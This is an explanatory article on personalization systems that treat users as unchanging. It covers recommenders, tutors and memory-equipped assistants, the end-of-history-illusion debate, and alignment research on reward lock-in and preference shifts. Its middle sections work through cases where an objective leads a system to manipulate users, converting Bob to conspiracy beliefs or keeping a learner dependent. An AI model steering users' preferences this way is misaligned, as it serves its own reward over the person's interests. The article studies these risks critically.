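# Personalization that assumes an unchanging user

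## What it means to assume that a user does not change

Personalization is the practice of fitting what a computer system shows or does to the person using it. Most personalization is history-based, meaning that the system records what a person clicked, watched, answered or said and uses this record to choose the next video, exercise or reply. It makes that choice through a user model, which is a stored or inferred description of the person's tastes, skills, goals and habits. The model may be a list of plain sentences or a row of several hundred numbers. In either form, it is based on past evidence but applied to the present, which is reasonable only to the extent that the person has stayed the same in between.

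### How three kinds of system build a user model

A recommender picks items, such as videos or songs, from a catalogue too large to browse. It uses a person's clicks, viewing time, purchases and any ratings to estimate how much they would like items they have not yet seen, often by drawing on the records of people with similar histories. It puts the items with the highest estimates at the top of the page, then records what the person does there. *Dynamic Personalization Through Continuous Feedback Loops in Interactive AI Systems* (He, 2026) gives a simple example of this going wrong. A reader with a history full of science fiction turns to non-fiction to prepare for an exam, but a recommender with a static profile keeps offering science fiction.

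A tutoring program sets exercises, checks answers and gives hints, so its user model mostly describes the learner's skill. Many tutors use knowledge tracing, which estimates, after each answer, the probability that the learner has mastered a skill. Others rely on a placement test or on the level the learner picked when she signed up. The program uses the estimate to choose the next exercise and decide how much help to give with it.

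An assistant with memory is a chatbot that carries information from one conversation into the next. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists the sources: past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files, and connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT searches these only when something in them is likely to improve the response. Anthropic describes a similar arrangement for its assistant Claude, which saves details both on its own and on request.

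*MAPLE* (Piskala, 2026) proposes a design for such assistants. The program analyses the question, retrieves the relevant stored preferences, adds them to the language model's input with an instruction to adapt, and generates the reply. A slower background process goes through finished conversations and saves its conclusions to the store. The user model has four parts: static attributes, current state, patterns of behaviour and anticipated needs. The static attributes, defined as "things that rarely change", are role, team and tenure, even though tenure changes every month.

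### The stationary user

A stationary user is one whose tastes, skills and goals the system treats as unchanging. Let θ(t) stand for these traits at time t, and suppose that what the person does at time t depends on θ(t), on what the system offers, and on chance. The user is stationary if θ(t) has the same value at every moment the record covers and every moment the system predicts. Behaviour can still vary from day to day, because offers and chance vary. But an answer from two years ago is as informative about the person today as an answer from this morning, so the system has no reason to give the newer one more weight.

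A system can update its user model every hour and still assume that the user does not change, if it treats each new observation as more evidence about a fixed quantity. Suppose a learner solves 20 of her first 100 exercises and then 18 of the next 20. A program that pools all her answers estimates her success rate at 38 out of 120, or about 32%, although her rate over the last 20 exercises is 90%. Each new answer changes the pooled estimate, but she would need about 114 more exercises at her new rate before it passed 60%.

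Designs differ in how much change they allow. Standard knowledge tracing allows for learning between exercises. But even a method meant for changing users may assume periods of stability. For example, He proves that a continuously updating algorithm converges on the best policy, but the proof assumes that preferences stay constant after a change.

Tastes, skills and goals need to be separated because one can change while the others stay the same. Tastes are what a person prefers when given a choice, skills are what a person can do, and goals are what a person is trying to bring about. A new job, for example, can change someone's goals overnight without changing their skills. Tastes show up in choices, but only among the items on offer. Skills show up clearly only when a person attempts something without help, and a goal may leave no trace until the person states it. A click on a beginner's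 lesson could reflect any of the three, since the user might like the presenter, be unable to follow anything harder, or need to teach a colleague.

A hypothetical user starts learning Python for data work in January. She watches introductory lessons on a video site, does exercises in a tutoring program, and asks an assistant to write the scripts her job requires that week. By June she can load, clean and plot a file on her own. The video site still puts beginner lessons at the top of her page because they make up her history. The tutoring program still opens each exercise with hints, at the level set by a placement test in January. The assistant still writes whole scripts because its notes include "new to Python, wants complete code". Her goal has also changed from getting a report finished to becoming an analyst, which means writing the code herself.

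Her assisted performance is how well she does with the assistant open, and her unassisted performance is how well she does alone, which is the usual test of whether she has learned anything. The two can differ completely. If the assistant writes the full script, it runs in both January and June, so a long record of working scripts contains almost no information about what she could write herself. If she solves an exercise after three hints, that is evidence about the hints as much as about her. This does not make help bad, and for someone who just needs a chart by four o'clock, assisted performance is all that matters. When to give help and when to withhold it is a research problem known as the assistance dilemma.

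### The argument in five steps

The worry is that the Python learner's three systems may hold her back as well as lag behind her. This worry is a chain of five claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. People change. Evidence for this has to come from measuring the same people at least twice, over roughly the span that the systems keep records, and for tastes, skills and goals separately.
2. The system predicts from their record. Companies' own documentation goes a long way here. An audit could go further by altering or ageing entries in a record and checking whether the output moves.
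3. What the system offers shapes what people practise. She watches the lessons at the top of the page, and she does not write the script that arrives finished. Only an experiment that varies the offer at random can establish this, since a good recommender offers what people would have picked anyway, and offers and choices would then agree without any influence at all.
4. The new record confirms the old one. It fills up with more beginner lessons, more hints and more requests for code. To show that this misleads the system, someone has to compare the user model with an independent measure, such as a test without help.
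5. So change is slowed. This takes two randomly assigned groups, one using a system that leans on the old record and one not, and a comparison of unassisted performance or of tastes some months later.

The conclusion describes lock-in, a state in which a system's reliance on a person's past makes it harder for that person to change. The argument can fail in several places. She may ignore the recommendations and search for harder lessons. Colleagues may teach her, so that her skill grows even while the record keeps confirming itself. The first four claims may also hold, but the slowdown may be too small to matter. Showing that her progress slowed requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, which no record of a single person contains, however long.

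### Whether people change, and whether they expect to

People change, but they may misjudge how much. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) surveyed more than 19,000 adults aged 18 to 68 for *The End of History Illusion* and found that people expect to change less over the next ten years than people ten years older report having changed over that same decade of life.

In their first study, 7,519 people filled in a short questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness). The researchers then randomly assigned them to fill it in again either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to ten years later. They compared the predictions of 18-year-olds with the recollections of 28-year-olds, those of 19-year-olds with those of 29-year-olds, and so on up to 58 and 68. People consistently predicted less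 change than those ten years older recalled. The same pattern appeared when 2,717 people were asked about values such as success and security, and when 7,130 were asked about their best friend and their favourite music, food, holiday and hobby.

Quoidbach and colleagues checked whether the older people had exaggerated how different they used to be by using MIDUS, an American survey that had tested the personalities of 3,808 adults twice, about a decade apart. On a stability scale where 1 means no change, the survey result was 0.52, compared with 0.51 for remembered change and 0.65 for predicted change. The memories therefore look accurate and the predictions of change too low. Jarrett (2013), in *"The End of History Illusion" Illusion*, objected that the comparison was indirect because the survey used a different personality questionnaire, and that nobody had followed the people who made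 predictions to see how much they changed.

The best-known figure comes from a much smaller study of 170 people. On average, people said they would pay $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, and $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago play next week. Jarrett reasonably thought this comparison unfair, because someone looking back knows what the later albums were like and may have seen the band several times since.

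The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg found a deeper problem, which is that people with no illusion would also produce the pattern in the data. *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013) explains this with an example. Someone scores 50 out of 100 on extraversion and expects to move 15 points in ten years, but has no idea in which direction. The best single guess at the future score is halfway between 35 and 65, which is 50, and the method counts that as a prediction of no change. More generally, if x is the present score and X the future one, then |E[X] − x| ≤ E|X − x|, which means the distance to the average future score is never larger than the average distance to the future score.

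Berreby relays the same objection to the study of favourites, whose data are closest to what a recommender stores. Suppose each of five favourites has a 40% chance of changing. The best prediction for each is "the same", so someone who answers all five questions this way predicts no changes, though on average two will change. *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* reports that when commenters on Ellenberg's blog reanalysed the raw data, the effect largely disappeared wherever the data allowed a correct analysis.

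One of the follow-up studies at least partly avoids the problem. In it, 1,163 people reported how much they had changed "as a person" and how much they expected to change, without having to guess the direction. The gap remained, but the study relied on memory and a vague question. *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality* supports a more charitable reading. Adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted but expected no further rise, which roughly matches what research on personality development finds for people of that age. The results may also depend on who took part. Most of the original samples came from the website of a television show and were about 80% women, and The Psychologist reports that Haas and Omura found differences in susceptibility between Japanese and American adults.

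Later work on life satisfaction did follow people over time. Harris and Busseri concluded in 2019 that most people were accurate or expected too much change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, reanalysed the same survey and found the opposite. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, then showed how both could be right. Ignoring direction, people predicted an average change of 0.82 points on a scale from 0 to 10 and actually changed by 0.97. Yet only 36% expected too little change, while 38% were accurate and 26% expected too much. The average gap is small, and Ellenberg's inequality applies to it too, because even perfectly calibrated people giving their best guesses would predict less change than they went on to experience. If the illusion is real, it is probably much weaker than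 the 2013 paper suggested.

The dispute is about what people expect, and the evidence that they do change is stronger. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) combined eight long-running surveys covering 166,971 people in four countries. Between the ages of 15 and 90, average conscientiousness moved by a total of 1.91 standard deviations and average extraversion by 1.29, as much as self-esteem or life satisfaction. A separate sample of 887 Americans had rated the Big Five personality traits as changing less than nearly everything else on a list of 25 characteristics. The averages moved by only 0.017 to 0.026 standard deviations a year, but individuals may well change more, because one person's rise cancels another's fall in an average. None of these studies measured skills, which a person can acquire in months. Evidence on tastes is thinner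 than on traits, although HorizonBench, a test of personalization over long histories, includes human data on preference change.

### The case for keeping a record

The same figures support personalization. If the average trait drifts by about a fiftieth of a standard deviation in a year, a profile from last year is still a decent guide to the user. Older data also make estimates more precise. For a learner who has not changed and gets half her exercises right, an estimate from 120 answers has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, compared with about 11 for one from the latest 20 answers. A tutor that used only last week's answers would give her too much help on some days and too little on others. Over short spans, treating the user as unchanging is often a sensible approximation.

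A record also saves people effort. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's 2026 account of a new memory system for ChatGPT, gives the example of an underwater photographer who asks what to buy for automatic flash control. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist, and the photographer has to work out what fits. With memory, it recommends a trigger that suits the photographer's camera housing and flash. In a similar example from Piskala, two colleagues, a senior engineer and a product manager three weeks into the field, ask the same question about AI and need different answers. In Piskala's tests, the proposed design raised the rate at which replies took account of the user's traits from 45% to 75%. This rate measures how well replies fit the profile, so a reply could score well even if the profile were six months out of date.

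Developers know that records go out of date. OpenAI writes that saved memories "tend to go stale over time", and after a trip to Singapore in July, its newer system changes the note to say that the user went, not that the user is going. Users can also correct what they find, although the memory summary they see may leave details out. But unlike a trip, being a novice has no set end date, and the Python learner has little reason to look for an old note about her while the scripts keep working.

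## How optimizing for a fixed set of preferences can hold a person in place

Correcting the old note would fix the Python learner's record, but it might not change what the assistant does for her. An assistant that knew exactly what she wanted in January, and aimed to satisfy those wants for the rest of the year, would keep writing whole scripts. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out when a system built to satisfy a person's preferences gains by keeping her as she is and when it gains by changing her. The results are mathematical and involve no real users, so they show that a reasonable-looking goal can lead to lock-in, but not how often it does.

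### From one reward function to many

A reward function assigns a number to each action a system might take in each situation, with higher numbers for better outcomes. If a user would rate a finished script 5 and a hint 1, those two ratings form a small reward function. In reinforcement learning, developers train a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over a number of steps, called the horizon. The training produces a policy, a rule for choosing an action in every situation.

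The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the system, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a single reward function. If that function represents a user's ratings, the user's preferences are fixed by construction, because the same function scores every step.

Carroll and colleagues let the user change. Their Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, has five parts, written ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

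- S is the set of states of the outside world, such as a data file that is loaded but not yet plotted.
- Θ is the set of "cognitive states" the person can be in. A cognitive state θ covers whatever affects her ratings, including preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A is the set of actions open to the system, such as writing a script or giving a hint.
- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) is the probability of each next world state and next cognitive state, given the current ones and the system's action.
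- R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) is the rating that a person in cognitive state θ gives to a step.

The important change is that T makes the next θ depend on the action, so the system can change the person who later judges it. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same person can rate the same step differently at different times. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Alice tells an assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food and later asks for some. A designer could treat θ as one more fact about the world and write a single reward function that depends on it, but would still have to choose which θ to use when scoring each step.

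### Scoring by initial preferences and by current ones

Two simple choices differ by one subscript. The initial-reward objective scores every step by the preferences the person had at the start:

U_initial = Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed from t = 0 to H − 1, where H is the horizon.

The real-time objective scores each step by the preferences the person has at that step:

U_real-time = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), over the same steps.

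Training a system on ratings collected from a user once is close to optimizing the initial-reward objective. Training a recommender with reinforcement learning to maximize clicks is closer to optimizing the real-time objective, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. These matches are rough, partly because they assume that the system can tell a user's cognitive state from what it observes. In practice, a learned reward function usually blends the ratings of many people at many times.

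Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, whom a system can either expose to conspiracy theories or leave alone. In his natural state, Bob rates exposure at −100 and being left alone at 10. If the system exposes him, he becomes a conspiracy theorist at the next step and rates exposure at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system then leaves him alone, he goes back to his natural state.

Under the real-time objective, exposing Bob twice scores 0 (−100 + 100), and leaving him alone twice scores 20. Over three steps, exposing him each time scores 100, and leaving him alone scores 30. So for any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted, even though he starts out hating the idea.

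Under the initial-reward objective, the system's behavior depends on where Bob starts. If he starts in his natural state, the system leaves him alone. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, it shows him conspiracies at every step, and if he loses interest for some other reason, it shows him more and turns him back into one. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, meaning that a person is "unnaturally kept" with one reward function during an interaction with an AI system. Asking Bob for new ratings every month may not end the lock-in, because his answers would reflect the preferences the system has maintained.

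Scoring by initial preferences can also push people away from those preferences. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that maximizes reward under his initial preferences encourages him to become a poet and keeps him one, though he now rates each step at −10.

Carroll and colleagues call Bob's situation normatively ambiguous, meaning that no single policy is optimal for every reward function a person could come to have. Natural Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a believer, while converted Bob wants it always to show them, even if he stops believing. If all the reachable versions of a person agreed on a best policy, the designer could use it, but when they disagree, the designer has to decide whose preferences to follow.

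### An illustration with a coach

The same mathematics applies to help with a task. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a novice rates "do it for me" 5 and "coach me" 1. Coaching makes her permanently skilled from the next step on, and she then rates "do it for me" 3 and "coach me" 8. If the system does the work instead, she stays a novice.

| Steps | Does the work every time | Coaches every time, scored by initial preferences | Coaches every time, scored by preferences at each step |
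|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 15 | 3 | 17 |
| 10 | 50 | 10 | 73 |

The system never coaches under initial preferences, however long the horizon, because the novice rates each coaching session 4 points lower than having the work done. Under step-by-step preferences, it does the work when the horizon is two steps (10 points, against 9 for coaching) and coaches when the horizon is three (17 points, against 15 for doing the work). No mixture of the two scores higher at either horizon.

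Keeping the ratings current solves only part of the problem. Carroll and colleagues consider a system that replans at every step using the person's current preferences. This would release Bob if he stopped believing in conspiracies on his own, but it wouldn't help the novice. At each step she rates "do it for me" 5 and "coach me" 1, so the system does the work and her preferences stay the same. She never becomes someone who prefers coaching, even though the system's model of her preferences is correct at every step.

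The step-by-step objective gives a good result here partly because of the ratings chosen. Suppose the skilled user is harder to please and rates the two options 2 and 4. She still prefers coaching, but coaching now earns 1 + 4(H − 1) over H steps, which is always less than the 5H earned by keeping her a novice. The system therefore keeps her a novice, because novices give higher ratings. Carroll and colleagues give a starker example, in which the person would rather the system did nothing in either of her two states (she rates doing nothing 5 against 0 in the first, and 25 against 20 in the second). The real-time objective still favours moving her to the second state, where ratings are higher. Adding up scores from different times assumes that a 5 from one version of a person is worth the same as a 5 from another, and it is hard to see how anyone would check that.

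The original numbers can also describe a user who starts out independent. She rates a short answer to her question 5 and a takeover of the whole task 1. A takeover makes her dependent from the next step on, and she then rates a short answer 3 and a takeover 8. A system that maximizes her total rating over two steps gives short answers. Over three steps it takes over, because that totals 17 rather than 15, and she becomes dependent. The longer horizon helped the novice but harms this user, and the arithmetic doesn't distinguish the two cases.

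Carroll and colleagues compare Bob's case with that of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch, and whose AI trainer can nudge her to work out. Tired Diana rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10, while energized Diana rates them at 100 and −100, the same ratings as in Bob's case. A general rule that considers only the ratings and how they change therefore cannot justify both the trainer nudging Diana and the recommender leaving Bob alone.

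A system that optimizes only one step ahead keeps serving clickbait, which attracts attention immediately but reduces trust later. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But long horizons can favor changing the user, as Carroll and colleagues prove for simple settings with two reward functions and a one-way change between them. If the changed user can give a higher average reward in the long run than the unchanged one, then under the real-time objective, changing her is always optimal once the horizon is long enough.

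### Eight objectives compared

If no horizon is safe in general, a designer might look for a better objective. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives by working out the best policy under each for a few small examples. The table shows how each objective's best policy affects Bob over three or more steps when he starts in his natural state.

| Objective | Preferences that score a step | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
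|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those held at that step | Converted | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Those held at the end | Converted | Ignores earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Those held at the start | Left alone | Lock-in |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have held at that step without the system | Left alone | Cannot aim for more than his natural development |
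| Constrained real-time reward | Those held at that step, with no influence on them allowed | Left alone | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Those held now, looking one step ahead | Left alone | Less capable, and still serves clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Someone has to pick |
| ParetoUD | All of them, each of which must do at least as well as under inaction | Left alone | Often permits only inaction |

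ParetoUD is the most cautious of these. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if it scores at least as high as the system doing nothing under every reward function the person could have. Among such policies, ParetoUD picks one that cannot be improved for one version of the person without making it worse for another. It works well for Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Every possible Taylor rates staying stuck as worst, so the system may encourage either career.

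Most of the objectives in the table look reassuring for Bob but not for Diana, because those that protect him from conspiracy theories also leave her on the couch. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be useful, and they doubt that any straightforward solution exists. Their examples are tiny, but one failure is enough to show that an objective is unsafe as a general rule. It does not show that the objective fails often, or that a designer with one narrow product could not choose a suitable one.

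Whether the novice learns anything depends on the system's objective. A system optimizing final reward coaches her even when there is only one step, because the skilled user looking back rates the session 8, but it would make the independent user dependent just as readily. Under ParetoUD, the system never coaches her if the status quo is having the work done, since any coaching is a loss by her present ratings. Under natural shifts reward, the result depends on what she would have done with no assistant. The system coaches her if she would have had to learn by the second step, because the skilled ratings apply from then on, but it never does if she would have sent the scripts to a colleague. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this hypothetical baseline is hard to pin down in practice.

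### When the preferences are unknown

Carroll and colleagues assume that the system has full knowledge of every reward function a person could have and of how each action changes which one she has. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, since the dilemma remains even with perfect knowledge. Real systems have to infer preferences from behaviour, and a learner's behaviour is a poor guide to them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies an observer who sees only the actions of someone still learning to act well. An observer who assumes that a beginner already acts optimally will mistake her clumsy methods for preferences.

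Other work focuses on keeping up with change. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an agent that stores a user's preferences, which can drift at any time, and revises its memory from feedback, for instance when a favourite drink changes. This improves on a fixed profile and suits change that comes from elsewhere in the user's life. In the coaching example, the agent has no drift to detect because its own help prevents the user from changing.

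A single rating also fails to distinguish between different kinds of preference. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, separate short-term wants, practical goals, longer commitments tied to identity, and abstract values, and note that these can conflict at the same moment. The Python learner wants the script by four o'clock and also wants to become an analyst, and a 5 for "do it for me" probably reflects only the first. Kanwal and Tran propose judging a system by how it affects preferences over time, including whether the user would endorse the changes on reflection. The difficulty is then finding out what she would endorse, but this approach at least takes her plans for herself into account.

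### A model of anchoring to past values

In Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person jumps between a few states. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) instead models gradual change in a whole population whose assistants have learned from the past. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, simulated 1,000 user-assistant pairs, by default for 10,000 steps. They represented each user's values as a point, V, in a 60-dimensional space. Two other points represent the assistant's estimate of those values (M) and the values that would serve the user best under current social conditions (E). E drifts slowly, and in some runs it also jumps.

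At each step the assistant moves its estimate part of the way towards the user:

M(t+1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t)

With λ = 0.1, the default, the new estimate is nine parts old estimate and one part present user. The user's values also move at each step, mainly by

α(M − V) + w(E − V)

The α term is the assistant's pull towards its estimate, which lags behind the user. The w term is what the user learns directly from the world. The simulation adds a pull towards the user's neighbours in a social network and a little random exploration. By default, α is 0.1 and w is 0.05.

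The stronger the assistant's pull, the further users fell behind the drifting environment and the worse they did. Users also took longer to recover from a sudden jump in E when the pull was stronger, and longest when the assistant was influential (α above 0.25) and slow to update (λ below 0.1). In a 150-step run with an extreme jump at step 30, users with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, while those with α = 0.5 stayed far from the new optimum and kept using their assistants heavily. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. Users in the model judge an assistant by how closely it matches their own values, so a user whose values are out of date has no reason to be dissatisfied with an assistant that is out of date in the same way.

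### From a simulated population to one person

A simulation of 1,000 people might seem to have little to offer on any one of them, but the central result does not need the crowd. Tomašev and colleagues also solve the equations for a single user and assistant in an environment drifting at constant velocity v. The user settles at a distance behind it of

(α + λ) / (λw) × v, which equals (1/w) × (1 + α/λ) × v.

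Without the assistant's pull, a user with the default w trails the environment by 20 steps' worth of drift. She trails by 40 steps with the default pull and by 120 with α = 0.5. If the assistant updates faster, with λ raised to 0.5 and α still at 0.1, she trails by 24. The extra delay depends on the ratio α/λ, so even an influential assistant adds little delay if it updates quickly enough.

Tomašev and colleagues also prove that the anchoring only delays a user's adjustment to a single shock. As long as all the rates are positive, any displacement the shock causes dies away, so a user whose environment jumps once and then stays put always catches up eventually. When the one-user equations are solved with the default λ and w, a user with α = 0.5 still has about 37% of the gap to close 120 steps after a jump, compared with about 6% for a user with α = 0.1. The users who looked trapped in the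 150-step run were probably still catching up. A long enough delay can still matter a lot to someone with one career, but a step in the model has no defined length, so it could be a day or a year.

The model's weak point is α, which nobody has measured. The model assumes that α is positive and that the pull is always towards the past. These assumptions guarantee a lag, so the simulation can show only how the lag's size varies with the other rates. As evidence that assistants influence people, Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. This is good evidence of influence, but the conversations moved people away from their earlier beliefs. An assistant that argues with its user may therefore have the opposite effect to the one in the model.

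Other assumptions in the model fit an individual badly. The model keeps the pull on a user's values constant however often she uses the assistant, so she cannot escape it by closing the app. It also assumes that she should follow the direction her environment takes, though Tomašev and colleagues concede that anchoring could protect people when norms shift for the worse. Finally, the model describes changes in values, not skills. Skill grows with practice, which the equations leave out, so they cannot represent a user who fails to learn Python because the assistant writes her scripts for her. The coaching example comes closer to her case, but its numbers are invented.

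*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) argues that language models absorb people's beliefs and feed them back. It reports sudden, lasting drops in diversity in real populations after releases of new GPT models, which fits that account. But people can become more alike while each of them changes a great deal, so a fall in diversity does not show that any particular person stopped changing.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest weakening the assistant's pull whenever the user is far from where the environment requires her to be, and restoring it once she has caught up. In simulation, this releases the user after a shock, especially if the assistant also updates its estimate faster in the meantime. The rule uses the distance between V and E, which is known in the simulation. A real assistant would have to estimate it from indirect signals. For the Python learner, that means knowing both what she can do now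 and what she is trying to become.

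## Recommenders that learn only from what they have shown

The Python learner's video site estimates her tastes from her clicks, but she can click only on what it shows her. It shows her the lessons it predicts she will click on, then uses her clicks to update its predictions for the next page. If it underestimates her interest in a lesson and never shows it, she can't correct the estimate by clicking. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) call this exposure bias in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*. A missing click may mean that she wasn't interested or that she never saw the lesson.

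Three faults can arise in this loop, and they need different remedies. Slow updating occurs when the system has new evidence but gives the old evidence too much weight. Missing data occurs when the system has no new evidence about an item because it stopped showing that item. Taste change occurs when the recommendations alter what the person likes, and it can happen even if the system's estimates are perfectly accurate, as the examples of reward lock-in showed.

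### A learner who has moved on

Suppose a learning site has shown a user 100 beginner lessons, of which she clicked 60, and 10 advanced lessons, of which she clicked 2. The site uses these averages, 0.60 and 0.20, as its estimates of her click rates, and always shows the kind of lesson with the higher average. She has since improved, and her true rates are now 0.30 for beginner lessons and 0.70 for advanced ones.

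Each beginner lesson shown pulls the beginner average down towards 0.30. After n more showings the average is about (60 + 0.3n) / (100 + n), which gives 0.45 after 100 showings and 0.33 after 1,000. The average stays above 0.20, so the site never switches and keeps getting 30 clicks per hundred recommendations when it could get 70.

The beginner estimate is too high because it updates slowly, and the advanced estimate is too low because it lacks data. Discounting her old beginner clicks fixes only the beginner estimate, which then reaches 0.30 sooner but still exceeds the advanced estimate of 0.20. People can outgrow lessons and still click on them 30% of the time. Discounting would help if she had come to dislike beginner lessons. If her true click rate were 0.10, the plain average would take 400 showings to fall to 0.20, and discounting would shorten that wait.

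A recommender can collect the missing data by exploring, which means sometimes showing an item that does not have the highest estimate in order to learn about it. Suppose the site shows an advanced lesson one time in ten. After 110 recommendations, it has shown 99 more beginner lessons and 11 more advanced ones. The expected averages are now 89.7 clicks out of 199 (0.45) for beginner lessons and 9.7 out of 21 (0.46) for advanced ones, so the site switches to advanced lessons. Discounting becomes useful once the site explores. If the beginner estimate had been correct at 0.30 from the start, the site would have switched after about 30 recommendations.

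A site with a very short memory might explore by accident. If it averaged only the last ten beginner lessons, there would be about a 15% chance that she had clicked on at most one of them. That would push the estimate below 0.20, and the site would show her an advanced lesson.

Exploration loses clicks when the user has not changed. If a learner's true rates are still 0.60 for beginner lessons and 0.20 for advanced ones, the exploring site gets 56 clicks per hundred recommendations instead of 60, and she gets ten lessons per hundred that she mostly doesn't want. Some methods reduce this loss by exploring where there is little evidence. The "upper confidence bound" method adds a bonus to each item's estimate, and the bonus shrinks as the item is shown more often. With the formula used in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019), the advanced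 lessons would score 0.20 + 1.25 = 1.45 and the beginner lessons 0.60 + 0.39 = 0.99, so the site would try an advanced lesson at once.

### Exploration by accident

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) describe a real case that looks much like this one in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. A short-video platform wanted its users to get more sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it gave a randomly chosen group a feed that ranked videos of celebrities urging people to go to bed higher than usual. That group's late-night use rose 14.75% during the campaign week, and its overall use rose 2.18%. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the platform removed the boost.

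Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing too few celebrity videos to people who would have liked them. It therefore recorded too few reactions to change its policy, a state they call an inaction zone. The boost supplied the missing reactions, and the recommender kept offering related videos afterwards.

Another possibility is that a week of celebrity videos gave people a new taste for them. The rise in use fits both explanations. Luo and colleagues favour the first because of how the mix of videos in people's feeds changed, and because the effect varied with how much of this content people had seen before. In either case, the exploration revealed what people would watch at three in the morning, which was the opposite of the campaign's aim.

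### When the recommendations change the taste

Jiang and colleagues, at DeepMind, study taste change separately from the other two faults. They write a person's interest in item a at time t as μₜ(a), which can change each time the system shows the item. They call the interest degenerate if its distance from the starting point, ‖μₜ − μ₀‖, eventually exceeds every bound. This happens under weak conditions. If the system keeps showing an item, interest in it becomes degenerate as long as high interest always has some chance of rising further and low interest always has some chance of falling further.

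The simulation has 100 items, and the system shows five of them at each of 5,000 steps. A click raises the person's interest in an item by a small fixed amount, and ignoring the item lowers it by the same amount. One of the simulated recommenders, the "oracle", always knows the person's current interests exactly, so it has no problems with slow updating or missing data. It still narrowed quickly to five items, as did two standard learning methods that explore. Only a recommender that picked items at random kept showing a wide range, and even then the person's interests drifted slowly.

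Exploration has mixed effects on how fast interests drift. Adding a little random noise to the oracle sped up the drift, because the noise uncovered items that were even more self-reinforcing. More noise slowed it. A steady supply of new items worked better, particularly for the upper confidence bound method, which shows every new item at least once, but the oracle's user kept drifting no matter how fast the catalogue grew.

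The model gives little evidence about whether real people behave this way. In an appendix, Jiang and colleagues consider the case where each showing pulls interest back towards a resting level, as boredom might, and find that interest then settles down whatever the system recommends. Which case applies to a given person and kind of item is an empirical question, and they acknowledge that nobody observes interests directly.

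In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021), Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues object that this model treats items as unrelated, whereas real recommenders use a click on one item to predict clicks on similar ones. Their model uses matrix factorization, which describes each person and each item by a short row of numbers and predicts whether the person will like the item from how well the two rows match. They prove that the numbers describing the person grow at every step, which tends to push predictions towards certainty that the person will like or dislike an item. In simulations, recommendations narrowed faster when the system stuck more closely to its top-scoring items.

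Slower updating reduced the narrowing in these simulations, whereas faster updating helped in Tomašev and colleagues' model because the change there came from the world rather than the system. Kalimeris and colleagues' model assumes that a person's true liking is always a little more extreme than the system's estimate of it. Each update therefore makes the estimate more extreme, and slower updating slows this process. That assumption also guarantees the amplification, so the proof is not evidence that amplification happens.

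The paper also reports a three-week test on Facebook with about 37,000 people in each of two groups, all of whom had been seeing a lot of videos with borderline nudity. For one group, Facebook cut the ranking scores of these videos to a tenth of their usual value. That group saw fewer and fewer of them compared with the other group, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. So Facebook had been showing these people more of the videos than was good even for engagement. The test did not measure whether their taste for the videos had grown beforehand.

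Later work has broadened the model and looked for ways to control the recommender's effects. De Pasquale and colleagues model users, the recommender and content creators in one set of equations, and treat breadth of exposure as a goal to balance against engagement over time. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that designers estimate how a recommender would shift people's preferences before deploying it, and penalize unwanted shifts. Designers still face the difficulty of deciding which shifts are unwanted.

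### Models that expect people to change

*Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (Koren, 2009) modelled changing tastes using more than 100 million film ratings that about half a million Netflix customers gave over six years. Koren first tried giving old ratings less weight, at many rates of decay. Predictions were best with no decay, even though people's tastes did change. Many old preferences persisted, and old ratings also helped to establish which films go together.

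Koren kept all the ratings and modelled the change instead. He described each component of a person's taste as the sum of a fixed part, a part that drifts steadily with time, and a part specific to the day:

p(t) = p + α · dev(t) + pₜ

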